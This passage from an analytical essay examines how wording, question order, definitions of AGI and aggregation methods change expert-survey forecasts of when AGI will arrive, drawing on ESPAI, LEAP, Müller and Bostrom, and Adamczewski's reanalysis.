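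Still, hidden doubts probably can't explain the whole gap. If a person's forecast starts with a constant yearly chance of arrival, she would have to add a one in three chance of "never" to double the wait until her 50 percent year. That would lengthen the wait until her 10 percent year by only about 54 percent, but in ESPAI that wait doubled. A one in three chance of "never" is also a lot to attribute to the typical respondent, since five in six of Müller and Bostrom's respondents named a 90 percent year.

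So several causes may contribute to the gap. An experiment could separate them fairly easily by adding a "never" box to half of the forms that name probabilities. If the gap shrank on those forms, hidden doubts that AGI will ever arrive would be part of the cause. Asking the same people both questions would also help, though they might make their second answers agree with their first.

### Which form to believe

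Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate, and they found no clear guidance in earlier research. They keep both forms in each round because they know the answers are sensitive to wording. They also conclude that if a seemingly unimportant change of wording can move the answers this far, even the average answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth.

Combining the two forms with equal weight is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which is better, but it doesn't remove the error. If one form is accurate, the average is wrong by part of the gap between them. If both forms give dates that are too late, or both too early, the average is also wrong. Adamczewski writes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He still combines the answers because he thinks the survey would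 be of little use otherwise.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date without asking for years or probabilities. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projected that rate forwards, ignoring any acceleration. The median projection was 19 years, close to the probabilities group's 17. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each projection covers a single area, and machines that match people in most areas could still fall short in others.

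Forecasts that have come due may eventually be more informative. In 2016 the years group gave probabilities for the following ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. But comparing the accuracy of the two forms is awkward, because one gives a probability for a fixed date and the other a year for a fixed probability. Converting between them requires assuming a shape for the curve.

### Does it matter which threshold comes first?

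A pollster who wants 20, 50 and 80 percent years has to choose which to ask for first. Müller and Bostrom listed their thresholds as 10, 50 and 90 percent, and ESPAI describes its own, in order, as a small chance, an even chance and a high chance. The Summit on Existential Security started with the 50 percent year. None of the AGI polls discussed so far reports having varied the order, so they provide no measure of its effect on the answers.

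There are good reasons to expect the order of the questions to affect the answers. Morgan asks for the best guess last to avoid anchoring. To see how much this could matter, suppose Dana's true 20, 50 and 80 percent years are 2030, 2036 and 2056. She gives her first answer correctly, but then moves only two thirds of the way from each answer to the next true year. If she starts with the 50 percent year, she moves from it towards each of the other two.

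| Order of the questions | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 80 | 2030 | 2034 | 2049 |
| 80, 50, 20 | 2034 | 2043 | 2056 |
| 50 first | 2032 | 2036 | 2049 |

Her 50 percent year ranges from 2034 to 2043 although her beliefs never change. The two-thirds figure is invented, and real respondents may adjust more fully or go back and correct their earlier answers. But if they adjust too little, the usual rising order would make the later thresholds come out too early, which could be one reason people who answer in years give earlier dates. ESPAI could test this without recruiting extra respondents. More than 800 people answered the HLMI question with named probabilities in 2023, and half of them could have been asked about 90 percent first.

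The order of the questions might also matter when the pollster names the years. Someone who first gives a 10 percent chance for the next ten years may then raise it too cautiously for 20 and 40 years. Asking about the furthest date first could produce higher probabilities for all the dates, and so an earlier 50 percent year.

### Comparing polls that used different forms

Most of the polls discussed so far that used probabilities gave respondents the probabilities and asked for years. These include the 2011 Oxford conference poll, Müller and Bostrom's email poll and the 2026 Summit poll. If the ESPAI result applies to these polls too, all of their dates are earlier than the same people's answers would have implied if they had been given years and asked for probabilities.

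It is better to compare these polls with only the ESPAI respondents who answered the same form of the question. This moves the 2023 date for HLMI from 2047 to 2040, which halves the 14-year gap between that round and the Summit's median of 2033. The rest of the gap needs another explanation, such as the two and a half years between the polls, the definition or the people invited.

The reverse adjustment is more speculative. The Summit's 50 percent year was about seven years away. If giving attendees years instead of probabilities had doubled that wait, as it did for the typical ESPAI respondent, the median would have been 2040. But the Summit's attendees are probably more like ESPAI's most optimistic respondents, whose wait grew only from 7 years to 10. The same increase would put the Summit's median at 2036.

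The same caution applies to shares of respondents. The Summit's organisers used the years attendees named to calculate that 73 percent gave at least even odds of AGI by 2035. If they had asked for that probability directly, fewer attendees might have answered 50 percent or more.

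## How much does the definition of AGI change the date?

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can move the date by decades. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the pooled 50 percent year was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for those that can do every occupation. That 69-year gap is about four times the gap between the two question forms.

Grace and colleagues got the earlier date by asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They got the later date by asking about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions covered only what is feasible and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

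If anything, FAOL should come before HLMI. A machine that can do every task can do all of a surgeon's tasks, so anyone who expects HLMI by 2047 should also expect machines to be capable of every occupation by then. Yet in every round of the survey, the forecast date for FAOL has been later than the date for HLMI. In 2016 the gap was also more than 60 years.

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
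|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. Adamczewski applied the survey team's method to the 2023 answers and published the 20, 50 and 80 percent years. His 50 percent year for occupations is 2110, six years earlier than the team's.

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
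|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The two questions are 20 years apart at 20 percent and more than 700 years apart at 80 percent. The 80 percent year of 2843 is a poor basis for planning because it comes from averaging everyone's probabilities, and the average can't reach 80 percent while a sizeable minority still gives low probabilities. But a poll that asked only for 20 percent years would make the two questions look far more alike than they do at 50 percent.

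The gap also appears in respondents' raw answers, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting. Among respondents who named years, the median wait for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

### Why "occupation" might push the date back

Before asking about all occupations, the team asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents then had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who got the task question weren't asked any of this first. Someone who has just picked the hardest job to automate has a concrete obstacle in mind for the next question, while "every task" may only bring to mind a vague picture of very capable software. This seems the most plausible of the proposed explanations, but the published results can't confirm it. Asking about the same four jobs before the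 task question would be a good test.

Grace and colleagues also suspect, from trying out the questions on people, that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated are evidence against this. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Management had 49, and a category covering the arts, sports and media had 39. Except in parts of healthcare and laboratory science, building a good enough robot isn't the main difficulty in automating these jobs. Other respondents in the same survey gave a pooled 50 percent date 17 years away for machines to install the electrical wiring in a new home, and 22 years away for them to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals.

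Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose the two questions otherwise described the same event. The chance of that event by 2051 would be slightly over 50 percent if science continued, but only 20 percent overall. Respondents would therefore have to believe there was at least a 60 percent chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent it by then. Some may fear a great war or a ban on AI research, but an average that high is hard to believe.

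Finally, respondents may have answered when machines *will* do every job, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's list of personal forecasts, separates the two dates. The author gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds that it will actually do half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to. Adoption could take much longer in the last occupation than in half of office work, but it would have to take about seven decades to explain the whole 2023 gap.

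More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Portfolio notes that differences in definition and question format may explain part of the gap in the latest round.

### One event or two

Adamczewski thinks it is legitimate to treat the two questions as two wordings of one question. He pools the answers with equal weight and gets a 20 percent year of 2048, a 50 percent year of 2073 and an 80 percent year of 2103. He also uses medians where the survey team used averages, so including occupations doesn't account for the whole change from 2047.

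His reason is partly that, if the team publishes two dates, people will repeat the one they prefer. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, none gave only the date for occupations, and 13 gave neither.

The objection to pooling is that if HLMI and FAOL are different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. A job may involve things that people wouldn't list as tasks, such as taking the blame for a mistake or noticing that the day's plan no longer makes sense. But human workers do those things too, so "every task" should cover them. HLMI and FAOL can therefore be different events only if respondents read "every task" more narrowly, perhaps as the self-contained problems on which researchers test AI systems. In that case, 2047 is their date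 for something much easier than what the definition describes.

A gap of more than 50 years has appeared in four rounds, which shows that the two wordings reliably produce different answers but doesn't settle the dispute. The team split respondents at random between the two questions, so those asked about tasks presumably held much the same views as those asked about occupations. The simplest reading is that most of them had no settled date for either event and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind. On either reading, 2047 alone is a poor summary of what these researchers expected.

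### What counts as AGI in each poll

Other polls differ more openly in what they ask about.

| Poll | How much work | Whom AI must match | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | Not excluded | No limit |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | More than 90% of 2025 roles | People in those roles | Not excluded | Lower than for people |
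| LEAP, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Excluded | Up to five times the human cost |

Müller and Bostrom's definition is the loosest. "Most" could mean just over half, and there is no limit on cost, so a machine that cost a million dollars an hour would qualify. It is also unclear whether the typical human for a task like surgery is a typical surgeon, which is a demanding standard, or a typical member of the public, who can't operate at all.

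The Summit's definition requires AI to be able to fully automate at least nine in ten roles. LEAP's definition requires AI to be good at every desk occupation, but allows it to fail at up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in each one. If clients mainly pay lawyers for the tasks AI can't do, AGI could exist by LEAP's definition while every lawyer stays employed.

Neither of these two definitions is strictly harder than the other, because a system could meet either one alone. A system with no robots that does all desk work better than nine in ten professionals, but costs twice as much as they do, would meet LEAP's standard. It would fail the Summit's on both cost and physical work. Cheap software and robots that can take over 92 percent of roles, from barber to accountant, but can't do a trial lawyer's job would meet only the Summit's standard.

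There is little sign that these differences in definition change the dates much. One Summit respondent gave a later date because of physical jobs, but would have moved it only one to three years earlier for computer work alone. LEAP leaves out physical work, yet its experts' dates are much later than the Summit's. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about 90 percent of tasks instead of every task and got almost the same year as the 2016 ESPAI. Different people answered these polls, so the comparisons are loose. Still, respondents seem to react less to the percentages and cost limits in a definition than to a single word that changes what they picture.

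### Choosing a scenario for 2030

The wording of a LEAP question caused two public disputes. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can slowly unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

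The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of panelists on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario, such as slow or rapid progress, as "best matching" the general level of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the chance that scenario would happen. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post by the institute, did the same and also gave a 28 percent chance of slow progress, though the question hadn't asked for the chance of either.

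Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the best match among three scenarios may still be a poor one. If AI stopped improving in 2025, slow progress would still be the closest description, so the 28 percent includes complete stagnation. Similarly, the 23 percent includes futures well short of the rapid scenario but closer to it than to the moderate one. One of the report's authors agreed that the results should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them, but thought it was still reasonable to present the numbers as probabilities with that qualifier.

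Bouchard worried mainly that the slow scenario already assumed so much progress that it would pull respondents towards high expectations. She put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000. The report's author replied that some respondents had thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that experts would presumably have given slow progress more than the 28 percent they did if they had found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that nobody can tell from one version of a question whether its wording influenced the answers. ESPAI's organisers would not have found the 69-year gap if they had asked only about tasks.

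She is right about that, but it doesn't show that the scenarios biased anyone. Her own estimate looks too low for at least the software part. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark, with an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take people about three hours. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of a task, the model would complete about half of the tasks that take people nine and a half hours. However, benchmark tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and they don't test the dishwasher part.

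### Predicting the panel

The other dispute was about asking people to predict what panelists would say. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and a 20 percent chance that the panel will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

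0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

Her forecast of the panel's verdict is 36 percent, although her forecast of rapid progress is 23 percent.

LEAP's actual question measured her belief even less directly, because it asked for a share of panelists. Suppose she expects 90 percent of them to choose "rapid" if that scenario happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. Her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as it did in LEAP, she should give the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, which is again 36 percent. If the penalty equals the size of the error, she should say 20 percent, because that is the likelier outcome. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning.

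Few respondents can have done this calculation during a long survey, and some probably just gave their probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misunderstanding the question. So the 23 percent mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute corrected the report and the forum post, and now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Its researchers defended the design because they want to score the forecasts later, and a vote can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a stubborn panelist who will call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. He also said that the error concerned one question and had no large effect on the report's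 five main findings.

According to titotal, the last point is fair, but a survey meant to find out what experts believe should ask them directly. The proposed remedy is to ask for the probability of each scenario and, separately, how the panel will vote. The institute would still have a question it can score, and readers would not have to guess what the experts believe.

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is better in one respect, because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree rather than a share of votes. Their answers still combine a forecast of AI with a forecast of the panel's judgment. With the error rates in titotal's example, someone who thinks there is an 85 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100 should answer about 80 percent.

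### Percentages and odds

Even when the event stays the same, the units can affect the answer. The study led by Karger compared percentages with odds and found that estimates of extinction risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. According to Bouchard, the median answer was 5 percent when people gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds. She says the question was about human extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues say it was about the risk from AI.

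The people who gave odds had also seen examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts the result shows that people who say 5 percent really believe the risk is tiny. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that it isn't clear which set of answers is more reliable. The author who replied to Bouchard sees the effect as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, not an ordinary wording effect.

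Asking for odds instead of percentages probably has little effect on the 20, 50 and 80 percent years, because people rarely confuse an even chance with one in a million. The effect is likely to be larger when a pollster names a year that is close. A sceptic asked for the percentage chance of AGI by next year may write 1, but might write "1 in 100,000" if the form asked for odds.

### When some people say AGI is already here

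Researchers' disagreement over what counts as AGI now includes whether it already exists. In early October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said AGI already exists. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years, while 3.9 percent thought it impossible.

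"A wide range" is much easier to meet than LEAP's "every" occupation, and it leaves out cost and physical work. A researcher could reasonably say that AGI exists by this definition but is decades away by ESPAI's. Some respondents may not have used the definition they were given. About 23 people said that AGI exists, but only about 20 said that current methods are enough to achieve it, so at least three of those who said it exists didn't choose that answer. More than half of the sample thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

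Most AGI timeline forms have no good place for someone who thinks AGI has arrived, because her 20, 50 and 80 percent years are all in the past. If a form accepts only future years, she has to skip the question or enter the earliest year available. Leaving her out makes the group's date later. For example, suppose everyone in the Cybernews poll who chose none of the answers above expects AGI in more than five years. The middle respondent is then near the start of the three-to-five-year group, but moves close to its end if the pollster drops the 23 people who say AGI exists. A pollster can avoid this by first asking whether AGI, as defined on the form, already exists.

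Differing definitions also make it harder to decide when a forecast has come true. If the Cybernews respondents voted under LEAP's majority rule but used their own definition, they would conclude in October 2026 that AGI doesn't exist, because fewer than a quarter of them say it does. ESPAI has no such rule, so two people could look at the same machines in 2047 and disagree about whether its forecast was right.

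## How do many answers become one headline year?

Suppose that, in a room of ten people, six think AGI by 2035 is 55 percent likely and four think it is 5 percent likely. If a speaker asks who gives it at least a 50 percent chance, six people raise their hands, but if she asks who gives it at least 80 percent, nobody does. One listener could report that most of the room expects AGI by 2035, and another that nobody is confident of it.

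Six raised hands out of ten show that six people think AGI is at least 50 percent likely by a given year, not that the room gives it a 60 percent chance. In this room nobody gives it more than 55 percent, and the average is 35 percent. If those six were certain and the other four were just short of 50 percent, the count would still be six, but the average would be almost 80 percent. If the six said exactly 50 percent and the others said zero, the average would be 30 percent.

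Asking about more thresholds narrows this range. If six hands go up at 20 percent, six at 50 and none at 80, the average is between 30 and 56 percent. With a count at every percentage, the speaker could calculate the average exactly. All ten hands would stay up through 5 percent, and six would stay up for another 50 points, through 55 percent. The total would be 10 × 5 + 6 × 50 = 350 percentage points, or an average of 35 percent.

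At the Summit on Existential Security, 73 percent of respondents gave at least even odds of AGI by 2035, so their average probability could have been anywhere from 36 to 86 percent. The forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* confused a share with a probability in its original figure of 23 percent for rapid progress.

### One curve for each person

Each ESPAI respondent gives three points on a curve, which is more information than a show of hands provides. To turn these points into a date, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average the curves.

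For the first step they use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here t is the number of years from the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100 percent. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k controls how it rises. Setting k = 1 gives the curve for a constant yearly chance, and a higher k gives a slower start. For each respondent, the software looks for the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the three stated probabilities and the curve.

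A respondent who gave the 2023 median answers for HLMI would put the 10, 50 and 90 percent years 5, 20 and 50 years away. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits these answers well, reaching the same probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

In the second step the analysts take one calendar year at a time and average the heights of all the curves:

average F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

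This average reaches 50 percent in 2047, which isn't the same as the average of people's 50 percent years.

Fitting curves adds assumptions, since respondents typed only numbers and never saw the curves. Adamczewski thinks the raw answers may be preferable when analyzing one question asked in one form. But averaging "50 percent within 20 years" with "30 percent by 2043" requires a curve for each person. The task and occupation questions also used different years, and each round of the survey has its own starting date for counting years ahead.

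### Bad fits that hardly mattered

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when the curve couldn't match all three, the fitting procedure tended to match two and fit the third poorly, and the third was always the 10 or the 90 percent point. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve implied odds of about 7,000 to 1.

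He blames the squared gaps. They treat an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50 percent and at 99 percent, although moving from 99 to 94 percent means accepting six times the chance of being wrong. He recommends minimising the log loss instead:

L = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Here p is the probability the respondent stated and q is the curve's value at the same point. The penalty grows very large when q approaches 0 or 100 percent and p does not. Adamczewski also tried proprietary curves he designed, which pass through all three points.

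More than 15 percent of the original fits were extremely poor, yet neither change had much effect on the combined forecast. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweighed the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small. Part of the reason is probably that the errors he found have little effect on an average of probabilities. Raising one person's 90 percent to almost 100 greatly changes the odds but adds only ten points to that person's contribution. If 15 percent of respondents had errors that large, all in the same direction, the average would move by 1.5 points.

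### Why averaging the years fails

Averaging the years people give, instead of using curves, doesn't work well because a year can't be earlier than today but can be arbitrarily late, which pulls the mean up. Among people who named years in 2023, the mean wait until a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

That mean is so high because the survey team entered 100 million years whenever someone wrote "never". If nine people say 10 years and one says "never", their mean is about 10 million years. Entering 10 million instead would make it about 1 million. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten numbers multiplied together, is a more reasonable 50 years. But it still depends on the invented number, since entering one million for "never" would make it 32.

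Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. A curve that stays at zero for millions of years adds nothing to the average probability for 2050 or 2100, no matter which enormous number the team picks. Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the choice.

### Mean, median or odds

There are several ways to combine probabilities for a given year. The mean adds them up and divides by the number of people. The median takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), then takes the geometric mean of those odds and converts the result back into a probability.

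| The ten people's probabilities for 2035 | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 55%, four at 5% | 35% | 55% | 26% |
| Six at 55%, four at 0.5% | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Four at 55%, six at 5% | 25% | 5% | 16% |

In the second row, the four sceptics say 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent. The mean hardly changes and the median doesn't change at all, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. This sensitivity is a reason to use odds if the sceptics have good grounds for their lower figure, and a reason not to if they are merely overconfident.

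The geometric mean of odds can't be used directly on ESPAI's data, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 percent. A single 0 makes the combined probability 0, a single 100 makes it 100, and if both occur it is undefined. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme values with milder ones, but the result depends heavily on the limit chosen. Raising probabilities below 10 percent to 10 and lowering those above 90 to 90 gave roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean. He considers that limit too strict, because the survey asked people for their 10 and 90 percent years.

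Taking the median of people's probabilities for each year and finding when it reaches 50 percent gives the same result as taking the median of their 50 percent years, apart from small complications with ties and even numbers of people. Suppose a speaker asks who gives AGI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, then by 2031, and so on, until half the room has a hand up. The median probability reaches 50 percent in that year. It is also the median of the people's 50 percent years, because each person's hand goes up when the speaker gets to the year in which their own probability reaches 50 percent.

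However, the median can jump when opinion is split. Two people change their minds between the first and third rows of the table, which lowers the mean by 10 points and the median by 50.

The mean forecast's squared error is also never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, a guarantee the median lacks. The mean of the room's ten forecasts for 2035 is 35 percent, which gives a squared error of 0.65² = 0.42 if AGI arrives and 0.12 if it doesn't. The ten people's own squared errors average 0.48 if it arrives and 0.18 if it doesn't. The median of 55 percent has a squared error of only 0.20 if AGI arrives, but 0.30 if it doesn't, which is worse than the ten people's average.

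This guarantee only compares the mean with the respondents' own answers. If they all make the same mistake, the mean will be wrong in the same way. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings, but leave open how informative their survey's averages are.

### Why the 80 percent year moves most

Adamczewski compared mean and median probabilities for six questions in the 2023 survey: HLMI, the full automation of labor and four single occupations. For all six, the median was below the mean in earlier years and above it in later years, so the median gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

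If 15 people in a hundred see almost no chance of AGI before 2200, the other 85 have to average 94 percent for the overall average to reach 80 percent by then. If there are 20 such sceptics, everyone else has to be certain. If there are 21, the average can't reach 80 percent until the sceptics' own curves start to rise, however sure the other 79 people are. The far end of an averaged curve therefore depends mainly on the people who expect AGI last. A median reaches 80 percent as soon as half the people do, so these sceptics can't delay it for centuries.

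Enthusiasts have a similar influence on the average for early years. If 20 out of 100 people are certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the other 80 see no chance of it, the average probability for 2030 is 20 percent, while the median is zero.

At least 15 percent of the people who answered ESPAI's occupation question in probabilities put the chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years at zero. Among those who answered in years, the most sceptical 15 percent put their 50 percent year at least 200 years away and their 90 percent year at least 500 years away.

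A respondent who gives full automation a zero percent chance within 10, 20 and 50 years hasn't said what they expect after that. They might expect it in 2090 or never, but the curve fitted to their answers has to rise somewhere. So an 80 percent year several centuries away partly reflects where the software made curves like this one rise.

The occupation answers are split as well as late. Adamczewski found that for 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents' curves showed very low probabilities and a few showed high ones. For 2080 and 2100, one large group was near zero and another was near 100 percent, so the average is an intermediate probability that few respondents hold. For 2500, most respondents were nearly certain, but a sizeable minority still lowered the average. Opinion about HLMI was less polarised and never split so clearly into two groups.

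### Adamczewski's dates

Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses medians and his flexible curves, and combines the task and occupation answers with equal weight. The first two rows show the dates from the earlier method.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% | From 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 years |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 years |
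| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 years |

The 20 percent years differ by at most 20 years and the 80 percent years by up to 740.

His 50 percent year is 26 years later than the familiar 2047. Most of the difference comes from adding the occupation answers, since medians and means gave nearly the same 50 percent years when he kept the two questions apart. At 20 percent, adding occupations and switching to medians both make the date later. At 80 percent, adding occupations should make the date much later, but switching to medians makes it earlier because the sceptics' very late answers no longer pull it back. The combined date is 2103, seven years earlier than the 2110 date for tasks alone.

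The old 50 percent year for tasks, 2047, is almost the same as the new 20 percent year for everything, 2048. A reader who remembers "late 2040s" and forgets the threshold could think the two analyses agree.

Using medians also makes the group look more confident, because the gap between the 20 and 80 percent years shrinks to 55 years even though nobody's answer has changed. The better choice depends on the purpose. The mean combines people's own uncertainty with their disagreement, which is useful for someone who doesn't know whom to believe. The median gives the middle of opinion but doesn't show how far the other answers are from it.

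Adamczewski rates his confidence that medians are an improvement as "very low" and calls the mean a reasonable option. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, but they barely changed the results. So the 80 percent year of 2103 depends heavily on the use of medians, which he chose mostly for convenience.

He suggests summarising the survey in one sentence, saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20 percent) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80 percent) by 2103. He adds that a writer could round the years to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything. A longer version attributes the dates to "the median expert", which he admits is a simplification because no respondent answered about either year. The median expert may not be one person, since whoever is in the middle for 2048 can be far from the middle for 2103.

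### How far apart the experts are

Adamczewski is most confident about showing how widely people's forecasts vary, a change that doesn't affect the dates. In his combined data, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1 and 60 percent. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

The quarter of experts who appear certain about an event up to 80 years away may not all be as overconfident as they seem, because some may never have written 100 percent. If someone's 10, 50 and 90 percent years are 5, 20 and 50 years away, the gamma curve fitted to those answers reaches about 98 percent by 2103. Some of the variation between experts also comes from the wording of the questions rather than from disagreement.

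The confidence band on the original charts is far narrower than the range of individual answers. In the 2023 survey, the people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave an average of 34.7 percent, and the middle 70 percent of them gave answers from 4 to 75 percent. If the standard deviation was about 30 points, which would be consistent with that range, roughly 857 answers are enough to put the average within about 2 points of the true average for researchers like them. A chart would then show a band from about 33 to 37 percent, which would contain only a small share of the individual answers.

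Even a band that doesn't represent sampling error may not show the range of expert opinion. In one chart in Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint, each bar starts in the year when the averaged forecast for a milestone reaches 25 percent and ends in the year when it reaches 75 percent. According to the caption, the bars represent the participants' combined uncertainty, not the uncertainty of the estimate. Like the averages for the two imaginary rooms, the bars can't show how much people disagree.

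### One headline date or two

Combining tasks and occupations changes the 50 percent year more than switching to medians does. Adamczewski is moderately confident in combining them, partly because their definitions are similar. He also argues that the survey team already combines people who named years with people who named probabilities, although the two groups' 50 percent years for HLMI were 17 years apart. Anyone who objects to mixing answers to different wordings should therefore object to 2047 as well.

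The argument works only if the two wordings describe the same event. Both forms of the HLMI question clearly do, since they share a definition. Whether the questions about tasks and occupations do is disputed. A combined date also mixes forecasts that include the risk of a major disruption to science with forecasts that leave it out.

The weights are another judgement call, as there is no obvious reason why the task and occupation questions should each count for half. In 2023, more than twice as many people answered about tasks as about occupations. Adamczewski redrew the occupation answers at random until the two questions counted equally. Without this step, tasks would have made up 69 percent of the pool and the combined dates would probably have been earlier.

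His count of citing papers somewhat supports his worry about selective quotation. All six papers he found that quote a single date quote the one for tasks, which would happen only once in 64 times if authors chose between the two dates by coin toss. But he took his papers from the first two pages of a Google Scholar search, which is not a random sample. Authors may also have innocent reasons for choosing the task date, since more people answered that question and the survey's abstract gives that date first.

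The omission can still matter because two of the six papers are about the economics of existential risk from AI, where it makes a large difference whether the date is 24 or 93 years away.

AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis and, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, recommended it to anyone interested in how to present experts' estimates. Adamczewski wrote that the group planned to use his code for later rounds. But press coverage of the round from December 2024 still gives two dates. Portfolio leads with the date for tasks, says the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18 since 2016, and then gives the date for occupations, which a reader who stops early will miss. A writer with room for only one sentence can also give both dates, since that takes no more space than explaining what a combined date means.

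## Who answers, and do they influence one another?

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when human-level AI would arrive, and the groups' median 50 percent years differed by up to ten years. Polls that disagree usually differ in wording as well as respondents. All four groups were asked the same question, so the differences come from who answered, or from chance, since some of the groups were small.

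The PT-AI group was 88 people who attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in 2011. The AGI group was 111 people from two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building general AI and one on its risks. EETN is the Greek association for AI, which had about 250 members, all of them published researchers. The TOP100 group was the hundred most cited living authors in AI. Everyone got the questionnaire by email and answered online.

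| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

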